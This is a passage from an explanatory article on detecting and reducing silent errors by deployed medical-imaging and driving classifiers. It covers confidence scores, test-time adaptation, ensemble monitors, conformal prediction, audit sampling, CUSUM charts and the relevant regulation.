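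3. Convert this distance to a number between 0 and 1, the share of correctly classified validation images with a larger distance. A value of 0.01 means that only 1% of them were further away. Convert the softmax confidence in a similar way, so that low values are also suspicious.
4. Combine the two numbers, s_r for the residual and s_m for softmax, as S = w · ln(s_m) + (1 − w) · ln(s_r). Choose the weight w that best separates right from wrong answers on ordinary validation images.

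Suppose two answers both have an s_m of 0.60, but one has a typical residual (s_r = 0.50) and the other a very unusual one (s_r = 0.01). With a weight of 0.80, the second answer drops as far in the ranking as if its s_m had fallen from 0.60 to 0.23. With a weight of 0.95, the drop is equivalent to s_m falling only to 0.49.

Removing the main directions matters because they mostly separate the classes, which softmax confidence already measures. Comparing an image with its predicted class, instead of with all training images, raised the AUROC of the residual alone by 5.6 points. When the residual was combined with softmax confidence, this advantage shrank to about 0.2 points on average, though it remained important on some natural shifts. CANARY might catch an error like the blue melanoma from the earlier example, but only if the network's features still encode the lesion's blue color.

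### How much does CANARY gain?

Shin and Kim tested five networks on 77 shifted versions of ImageNet, for a total of 385 combinations. CANARY did at least as well as softmax in 382 combinations by excess AURC and in 379 by AUROC. Its few losses were no larger than the random variation between runs. None of the 19 other scores they tested was as consistent. But 375 of the combinations used artificially damaged versions of the same ImageNet photographs, so the tests were much less varied than the count suggests.

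The gains were small, as these averages over the 77 shifted sets show.

| Network | Weight on softmax | Excess AURC, softmax | Excess AURC, CANARY | AUROC, softmax | AUROC, CANARY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.95 | 5.82% | 5.78% | 0.8537 | 0.8545 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.95 | 8.23% | 8.13% | 0.8389 | 0.8401 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.80 | 6.14% | 5.69% | 0.8531 | 0.8576 |
| Swin-B | 0.80 | 7.42% | 6.66% | 0.8298 | 0.8377 |
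| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.70 | 8.75% | 7.80% | 0.8318 | 0.8406 |

EfficientNet-B4 gained the most from CANARY. Softmax ranked a wrong answer above a right one in 16.8% of pairs, and CANARY reduced this to 15.9%. The largest improvement was on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, cartoons and other artistic versions of ImageNet classes, where the same network's excess AURC fell from 14.0% to 10.9%. On the difficult photographs of ImageNet-A, the share of wrongly ranked pairs fell only from 37.6% to 36.0%, so more than a third were still ranked wrongly.

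Developers can roughly predict whether CANARY will help, because it gained most on networks whose softmax confidence was worse at ranking errors on ordinary images. Of two versions of ViT-B/16 with the same design and pretraining data, the one with the weaker softmax ranking gained 0.42 points of AUROC under shift, and the other gained 0.08. CANARY adds only about 50 microseconds per image on a desktop graphics card.

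CANARY cannot catch an error when even the image's residual is typical of the wrong class. Malignant lesions that the network classifies as benign may well be such cases. Shin and Kim suggest adding information from outside the features to detect these errors. They have not yet tested the method on medical images.

### Does altering the image reveal errors?

Another approach is to change the image slightly and check whether the model's answer changes. If a model labels a photograph "cat" but switches to "dog" after a two-degree rotation, the first answer seems unreliable. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) tests this with six mild changes: rotation, brightness, contrast, noise, blur and JPEG compression. Its consistency score combines how often the answer stays the same with how little the confidence moves.

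On ordinary images, the score was worse than softmax confidence at detecting errors in every family of models. For convolutional networks pretrained on ImageNet, its average AUROC was 0.819, against 0.876 for softmax, and it took 8 to 15 times as long to compute.

A short proof helps to explain why. Let γ be the leading logit's margin over the runner-up, and let Δ be the list of changes in all the logits when someone alters the image. For the answer to change, the leader's fall plus a rival's rise must be at least γ. If these two changes are a and b, then a + b is at most √2 · √(a² + b²), and √(a² + b²) is at most the length of Δ. So the answer can change only if

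γ ≤ √2 · ‖Δ‖

For example, a margin of 2 disappears if the top score falls by 1 and the second-highest rises by 1, which gives Δ a length of about 1.41.

The margin γ comes from the original image, so altering the image can add information only if wrong answers tend to move differently from right answers with the same original logits. Kalita and Singh compared answers with similar margins and found that the size of the movement barely separated wrong answers from right ones (AUROC 0.515). Among answers with at least 90% confidence, where silent errors are found, checking whether the answer stayed the same detected errors no better than guessing (AUROC 0.508), while the margin reached 0.773.

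On CIFAR-10 photographs with added noise, by contrast, models were very overconfident, and consistency beat the margin by 0.05 to 0.11 in AUROC. Blurring was the most useful change, and on its own it gave an AUROC of 0.878, against 0.753 for the margin. Blur removes some of the noise, so an answer that changes after blurring probably depended on the noise.

A developer would struggle to use this gain without knowing the shift in advance. Kalita and Singh trained a model to combine consistency with confidence. When they trained it on labelled images with some types of noise, adding consistency raised the AUROC on another type of noise by 0.067. When they trained it only on other kinds of damage, such as blur and fog, the gain on noise was 0.002. In the same test on blurred images, adding consistency lowered the AUROC by 0.046.

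Averaging a model's predictions over altered copies of an image worked better than checking whether the predictions agreed. For 14 networks trained on CIFAR-10, averaging over mirrored and slightly moved copies gave an AUROC of 0.939 on ordinary images, compared with 0.920 for softmax on the original alone. In a separate group of 13 models, averaging only matched softmax.

Retinal scans showed most clearly that a stable answer can be wrong. One ResNet-18 classified only 63% of the scans correctly but kept its answer after 91% of the changes. This was partly due to label shift. Scans showing drusen (deposits under the retina) made up 8% of the training images but a quarter of the test images. The model recognised only 12% of them, and its wrong answers on these scans were as stable as its other answers.

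## What reduces silent errors in deployed systems?

Developers can reduce silent errors by making the model wrong less often, checking its answers against independent information, or keeping it away from images it handles badly. Each method helps in some tests and fails in others, so hospitals and car makers also need to look for the errors that remain. The most dependable way to find them is to label a random sample of cases, because random selection doesn't depend on the model's confidence.

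### Training on more kinds of image

Training on images from a new source prepares a model for that source, and it can break a correlation that held only at the old one. Zech and colleagues found that a pneumonia model trained on data from two hospitals did better on images from Indiana than models trained on data from only one.

Adding a source of training data can also create a shortcut. *When More is Less* (2023) tested this with chest X-rays from four hospitals. In 43% of the combinations of training set and disease, adding another hospital's images lowered performance on the group of patients the model served worst. One cause was that the disease was more common at one hospital than at the other, so a model could use the look of a hospital's images to help predict the diagnosis. Discarding images until the disease was equally common at both often helped, but in some cases the model trained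 on the balanced data still did worse than one trained on the original images from one or two hospitals.

Augmentation takes less work because developers alter images they already have, for example by blurring or darkening them, and keep the labels. The model then learns that these changes do not affect the answer. Extra training recovered most of the accuracy lost on the photographs redrawn as bent vertical lines. But developers have to guess which changes will occur, and blurring images would not teach a classifier about a new type of melanoma.

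Guan and colleagues warn that a model retrained on recent images can lose what it had learned about rare conditions or small groups of patients. Developers can limit this by mixing old images into the new training set and testing the model on both old and new images.

### Adapting a model to unlabelled images

Test-time adaptation adjusts a model while it is in use, without new labels. The simplest version changes only the normalisation layers, which rescale each feature using an average and a spread recorded during training. If new images are darker, those recorded values no longer fit, so the method recalculates them from each incoming batch.

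A popular extension, TENT, also adjusts a few of the network's weights to make its predictions more confident by minimising their entropy, −Σ p log p. The entropy is 0.67 for probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, but only 0.33 for 0.9 and 0.1. This helps if the model's leading answer is usually right.

*When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (Guha Majumdar and Saha, 2026) tested both methods on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 75 combinations of image damage and severity. TENT raised average accuracy by 13.3 points, and recalculating the averages alone raised it by 12.2. TENT's gain was 25 points at the highest severity and 4 at the lowest. Each method reduced accuracy in six or seven of the 75 conditions, mostly slight changes in brightness, fog or contrast where the original model was already at least 90% accurate.

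The failures can be much worse on medical images. In *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026) trained a model on tumour slides from one Camelyon17 hospital and adapted it to other hospitals by minimising entropy.

| New hospital | Patches with tumour | Called tumour before adaptation | Called tumour afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 4 | 50.2% | 37.2% | 47.6% |
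| Hospital 5 | 50.4% | 15.0% | 0.0% |

At Hospital 5, the shift had already caused the model to classify most tumour patches as normal. Adaptation made the model more confident in those errors, and the adapted model classifies all the other tumour patches as normal too. Because the method works by raising confidence, a confidence threshold would probably accept most of the errors.

Nielen and colleagues propose giving less weight to images that receive the more common answer. With two classes, each image's weight is 1 divided by twice the share of images that got the same answer, so at Hospital 5 a "normal" answer would start with a weight of 0.59 and a "tumour" answer with 3.33. Across all pairs of hospitals, this raised a ResNet-50's average accuracy from 87.4% to 96.5%, while ordinary entropy minimisation reached 87.9%. Treating both answers equally suits slides that are half tumour, but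 might not suit breast screening, where fewer than 1% of women have cancer. The researchers warn that the method may do worse when the mix of classes shifts.

Averages can also hide harm to individual patients. In *Should This Case Be Adapted?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) adapted a model that outlines the heart on MRI scans to each of 230 scans, starting from the original model each time. The average overlap with the correct outline did not change, but the outlines got worse on 58.7% of the scans. They then added a rule that discards the adaptation when its first step changes the outline too much. The rule cut the share of scans with worse outlines to at most 20%, but the average overlap was still no better than without adaptation. On prostate scans, adaptation alone had raised the average overlap from 0.738 to about 0.753, and adding a similar rule removed nearly all of that gain.

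Even successful adaptation can make errors harder to notice. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) reports that TENT tripled a model's calibration error on noisy CIFAR-10 images by making it overconfident. A hospital that adapts its model would therefore need to reset its confidence threshold, which requires labelled images. *A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods* (2025) compared 20 methods on seven types of medical image and found that several performed much worse when centres or devices differed greatly, which is when a hospital would most need adaptation. In *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) call adaptation a temporary solution and recommend pairing it with an alarm that signals when the model needs retraining.

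### A second sensor

A second sensor helps most when it fails for different reasons from the first. Radar, for example, still works in sun glare that blinds a camera. In the MUSES tests of street scenes, extra sensors raised the score by about 7 points.

Assuming that the sensors fail independently can lead to overestimating this benefit. Suppose that a camera and a lidar each miss 2% of vehicles in clear air, and that in dense fog, which scatters laser light too, the camera misses 40% and the lidar 30%. If a fifth of driving is in fog, the camera misses 9.6% of vehicles overall and the lidar 7.6%. Multiplying these overall rates gives an estimate that both sensors miss 0.7% of vehicles. Even if their failures are independent within each type of weather, both actually miss 2.4%, because fog makes both sensors more likely to fail.

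The software also has to act on what the extra sensors detect, which Uber's test car in Tempe did not do in time.

### Five models that check a commercial product

Hospitals can rarely see inside the products they buy, so they often cannot use scores based on a model's features or probabilities. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, a Stanford policy brief by Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026), recommends checking each answer with an ensemble of separately built models. Their version looks for bleeding in the brain on CT scans. Five networks of different designs examine the same scan as the product, and the monitor counts how many agree with the product's answer.

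*Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) reports measurements from running the monitor on 2,919 stored scans alongside a product cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

| Ensemble | Product right | Product wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five agree with the product | 1,479 | 138 | 8.5% |
| At least one disagrees | 848 | 454 | 34.9% |

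Disagreement is therefore a useful warning, but all five models agreed with the product on 23% of its errors. Most of those scans showed either a very faint bleed or something that closely resembled one, such as a calcification. Differences in model design did not prevent shared mistakes on scans that are hard for everyone.

Flagging every disagreement would flag 45% of the scans, so the researchers chose narrower rules. The monitor flags a "bleed" answer if at most two of the five models agree with it, and a "no bleed" answer only if none do. Warnings about "bleed" answers were worthwhile however common bleeds were, but warnings about "no bleed" answers helped more when bleeds were common. When 30% of patients had a bleed, correcting the flagged "no bleed" errors would have improved accuracy by 3.4%, with false alarms on 1.1% of scans. When 5% had one, the improvement would have been 0.41%,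 with false alarms on 1.4% of scans.

Fang and colleagues conclude that false alarms outweigh the benefit in the second case, but they weigh a false alarm the same as a corrected error. At these rates, 1,000 scans that the product marks as clear would lead to roughly 14 unnecessary second looks and the detection of four missed bleeds, which many hospitals would accept. The figures also assume that the radiologist corrects every flagged error.

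### Limits on where a system may run

A manufacturer can also restrict a system to the conditions it was built for. In driving, these conditions are called the operational design domain and may include road types, speeds, weather and time of day. In the earlier example of a city where 4% of images had sun glare, the pedestrian detector's error rate would fall from 4.32% to 2.00% if the car did not rely on it in glare.

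The car would have to recognise glare to do this. If it noticed only three-quarters of the glare images, the error rate would be 2.60%. A limit based on a map, a clock or a weather report doesn't require the car to recognise the condition itself. Waymo set such a limit when it stopped its cars from driving at times and places with a high risk of flooding.

A limit on a tool's use can also cause harm if people don't know about it. *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (Royal College of Radiologists, 2026) describes a hypothetical emergency department whose tool moves abnormal head scans to the top of the radiologist's list. The tool is not approved for children, so it does not move up the scan of a child with a brain bleed. The radiographer notices the bleed but assumes the tool will flag it, and the report is hours late. The department then changes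 its system to put every child's head scan at the top of the list.

Hospitals cannot always find out a product's limits. The guidance cites a study in which suitability for children was unclear for 41% of AI devices, and it advises hospitals to get written confirmation from the supplier.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers, chosen so that the set contains the correct one at a stated rate. If the set contains more than one answer, a person can decide.

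Suppose a hospital wants the model's set of possible labels to include the correct one for 90% of X-rays, and it has 99 labelled X-rays that the model did not train on. It scores each one as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct label, then sorts the scores from smallest to largest. With n images and an allowed miss rate of α, the cut-off is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, which here is the 90th smallest. If that score is 0.70, the set for a new X-ray includes every label with a probability of at least 0.30. An X-ray with label probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12 gets one label, while one with 0.65 and 0.35 gets both and goes to a radiologist.

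The 90% guarantee holds on average over all images, not for the single-label answers alone. If 400 of 1,000 X-rays get both labels, those 400 answers cannot be wrong. All 100 misses that the guarantee allows could then be among the other 600, giving a silent error rate of 17% for single-label answers.

The guarantee also requires the new images to be exchangeable with the labelled ones, meaning that their order carries no information. This holds when all the images are drawn at random from one source, but distribution shift breaks it. Suppose the prediction sets miss the correct label on 5% of day images and 55% of night images. The overall miss rate is the guaranteed 10% when night images make up 10% of the total, but it rises to 25% when they make up 40%.

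*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) shows how to restore the guarantee. The method weights each labelled image's score by how much more common such images are in deployment than in training, and gives the new image a weight too. Like other uses of importance weights, it requires that the labelling rule is unchanged and that every deployment image could have occurred in the original source. The weights must also be known exactly, so if the hospital estimates them, the guarantee is only approximate.

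The blue melanoma from the earlier example shows why the weights matter. If they account for colour, the melanoma gets such a large weight that its set includes both labels, and a doctor examines it. If the hospital estimates the weights from features that ignore colour, the melanoma looks like an ordinary benign lesion and its set contains only "benign". Dolin and colleagues add that exchangeability is a fragile assumption in hospitals, where patients' cases are linked by time, place and treatment.

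### Auditing a random sample

An audit compares the model's answers with correct labels for a sample of recent cases. The sample should be random because the confidence score has already caught any errors in the referred cases. A hospital that mainly wants to find silent errors can sample only the accepted answers.

The number of cases depends on how small a rise the hospital wants to detect. For a normal error rate p₀ and a raised rate p₁, the usual approximation is

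n = [1.645 · √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 · √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

where 1.645 corresponds to a one-sided 5% false alarm rate and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the rise. For a rise from 4% to 8%, n is about 190. The hospital would expect about 8 errors in 190 cases at the old rate and 15 at the new one, and would raise an alarm at 13. Because errors come in whole numbers, the exact false alarm rate is 4.3% and the exact chance of detection is 76%. Detecting a rise from 4% to 5% would take about 2,560 cases.

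A random sample contains few cases of a rare disease. In a screening programme where 0.8% of women have cancer, 190 mammograms would include only one or two cancers, so the audit could detect a rise in false alarms but not in missed cancers. To collect 190 cancers, the service would have to screen nearly 24,000 women and wait for their diagnoses.

Easier audits can miss silent errors. The simple version of the Royal College's example protocol for collapsed lung reviews only the X-rays the AI flagged, so it cannot find a case the AI missed. The more thorough version compares the AI's answers with radiologists' reports and investigates disagreements, but it counts a case as correctly negative if both the AI and the radiologist missed the collapsed lung.

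Radiologists who see the AI's answer may also come to agree with it more often. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, asked readers at two NHS trusts to accept or reject an AI product's findings on chest X-rays in ten sessions over three months. Agreement stayed stable at one trust and rose at the other. The readers may have been deferring to the AI, or they may have learned to interpret its output better. Either way, a falling disagreement rate does not prove that errors are falling, and people labelling an audit sample should do so before they see the model's answer.

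### Adding up small changes with a CUSUM chart

A hospital that labels a few cases a day does not have to wait for 190 of them. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations over time and raises an alarm when the total gets too large. For a quantity x, such as the daily error rate, with a normal average of μ, the running total on day i is

S_i = max(0, S_{i−1} + x_i − μ − K)

and the alarm sounds when S exceeds a threshold H. Subtracting K each day makes the total drift back to zero while nothing has changed. Users normally set K and H as multiples of the standard deviation of x. Suppose K is 0.5 standard deviations and H is 4, and that the error rate is 1.2, 0.3, 1.6, 1.4 and 2.1 standard deviations above average on five successive days. The totals are 0.7, 0.5, 1.6, 2.5 and 4.1, so the alarm sounds on the fifth day, although no single day was extreme. A second total can track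 changes in the other direction.

In *Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis* (July 2026), Prathapan, Samala and colleagues tested CUSUM on a model that looks for breast cancer. They tracked the share of mammograms the model called negative, which requires no labels. When that share moved by 1.5 standard deviations, CUSUM detected the change in an average of 5 days, with 293 days between false alarms.

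A change of 1.5 standard deviations can be large. If a clinic reads 40 mammograms a day and the model calls 85% of them negative, it is a change of about 8.5 percentage points in the daily share of negative calls. Smaller changes take longer to detect. In *Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models* (2024), Prathapan, Samala and colleagues simulated a fall in a model's average performance from 0.86 to 0.83, or 0.6 standard deviations.

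| H | K | Average days to detect the fall | Average days between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 27 | 404 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 37 | 1,251 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 184 | 8,197 |

Like other tests that use no labels, a chart of the model's answers doesn't reliably show whether errors have increased. The share of negative answers may change because more women have cancer, and it may stay the same if extra missed cancers balance extra false alarms. With labels, the chart can track errors directly. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) used such a chart to detect a fall in the share of cancers found after researchers added more women from groups the model performed poorly on, including women aged 80 or over.

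### What the rules require

In Britain, manufacturers must by law monitor their medical devices after sale. Since October 2024, healthcare providers have also had to keep an inventory, including current versions, of software that helps interpret X-rays, CT and other images made with ionising radiation. The Royal College's guidance of March 2026 goes further, but it is professional advice, not law. It recommends that each department name a person responsible for monitoring, audit the AI's answers regularly, track how often staff disagree with them, and check results separately for different scanners. It also advises departments to be especially alert after an update to the AI or the imaging equipment. Each department chooses its own sample size and alarm threshold. In one example from the guidance, a rise in disagreement from 3% to 8% over two audits leads to a review.

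The FDA has moved towards overseeing AI devices throughout their use, but it has not given hospitals a general duty to audit them. Its draft guidance of January 2025 recommends, but does not require, that manufacturers plan how to monitor performance after release. Manufacturers can also get specified model updates approved in advance. In September 2025, the agency was still asking the public how best to measure AI devices' performance in use, and the Stanford brief of May 2026 describes guidelines for real-time monitoring as limited. US law does require manufacturers to report deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions, but a silent error is reported only if somebody discovers it. The brief suggests requiring vendors to provide monitoring as a condition of deployment and having a professional body, such as the American College of Radiology, oversee it.

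Some regulations explicitly require driving systems to recognise their limits. United Nations Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers cars that keep their lane without constant supervision by the driver. It requires the system to recognise every situation in which it must hand back control. The European Union's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles also require a system to detect when it is reaching the limits of its approved conditions. Neither applies to Tesla's FSD in the United States, where NHTSA is using its power over safety defects to investigate whether the software fails to recognise poor visibility.

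### Cost, late labels and too many alarms

The main objection to monitoring is that it uses up the time AI was supposed to save. If labelling a case takes five minutes, an audit of 190 cases takes a specialist 16 hours, and a hospital may have a dozen products. The Stanford monitor needs no labels in use, but its developers trained it on up to 18,370 labelled scans, and each new task would need its own set. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* notes that hospitals need statistical support to choose and run control charts, and Luis and colleagues report that many lack both the specialists and the digital systems. The Royal College accepts that monitoring should be lighter for low-risk products, so that it does not cancel out the gains from AI.

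Delays in getting labels are harder to fix with money. A breast-screening service can pay for a second reading this week, but it still has to wait to learn which cancers both readers missed. Until then, it can use charts of the model's outputs only to decide whether to investigate further.

Each additional monitoring chart raises the chance of a false alarm. Luis and colleagues monitored every finding on a chest X-ray separately, with one chart for too many positive answers and another for too few, and gave each chart a 5% chance of a false alarm over the study. Ten findings would need 20 charts, and if the charts were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 64%. Staff who investigate several alarms and find nothing may start to ignore them. A hospital can reduce the number of false alarms by charting only the findings where a missed diagnosis would do the most harm.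 It can also decide in advance who will investigate each alarm.

Monitoring data also has to be kept long enough to be analyzed. In the same study, the monitoring system deleted its raw data after 30 days, and the researchers collected the second trust's data too late to report whether its images or the AI's answers had changed.
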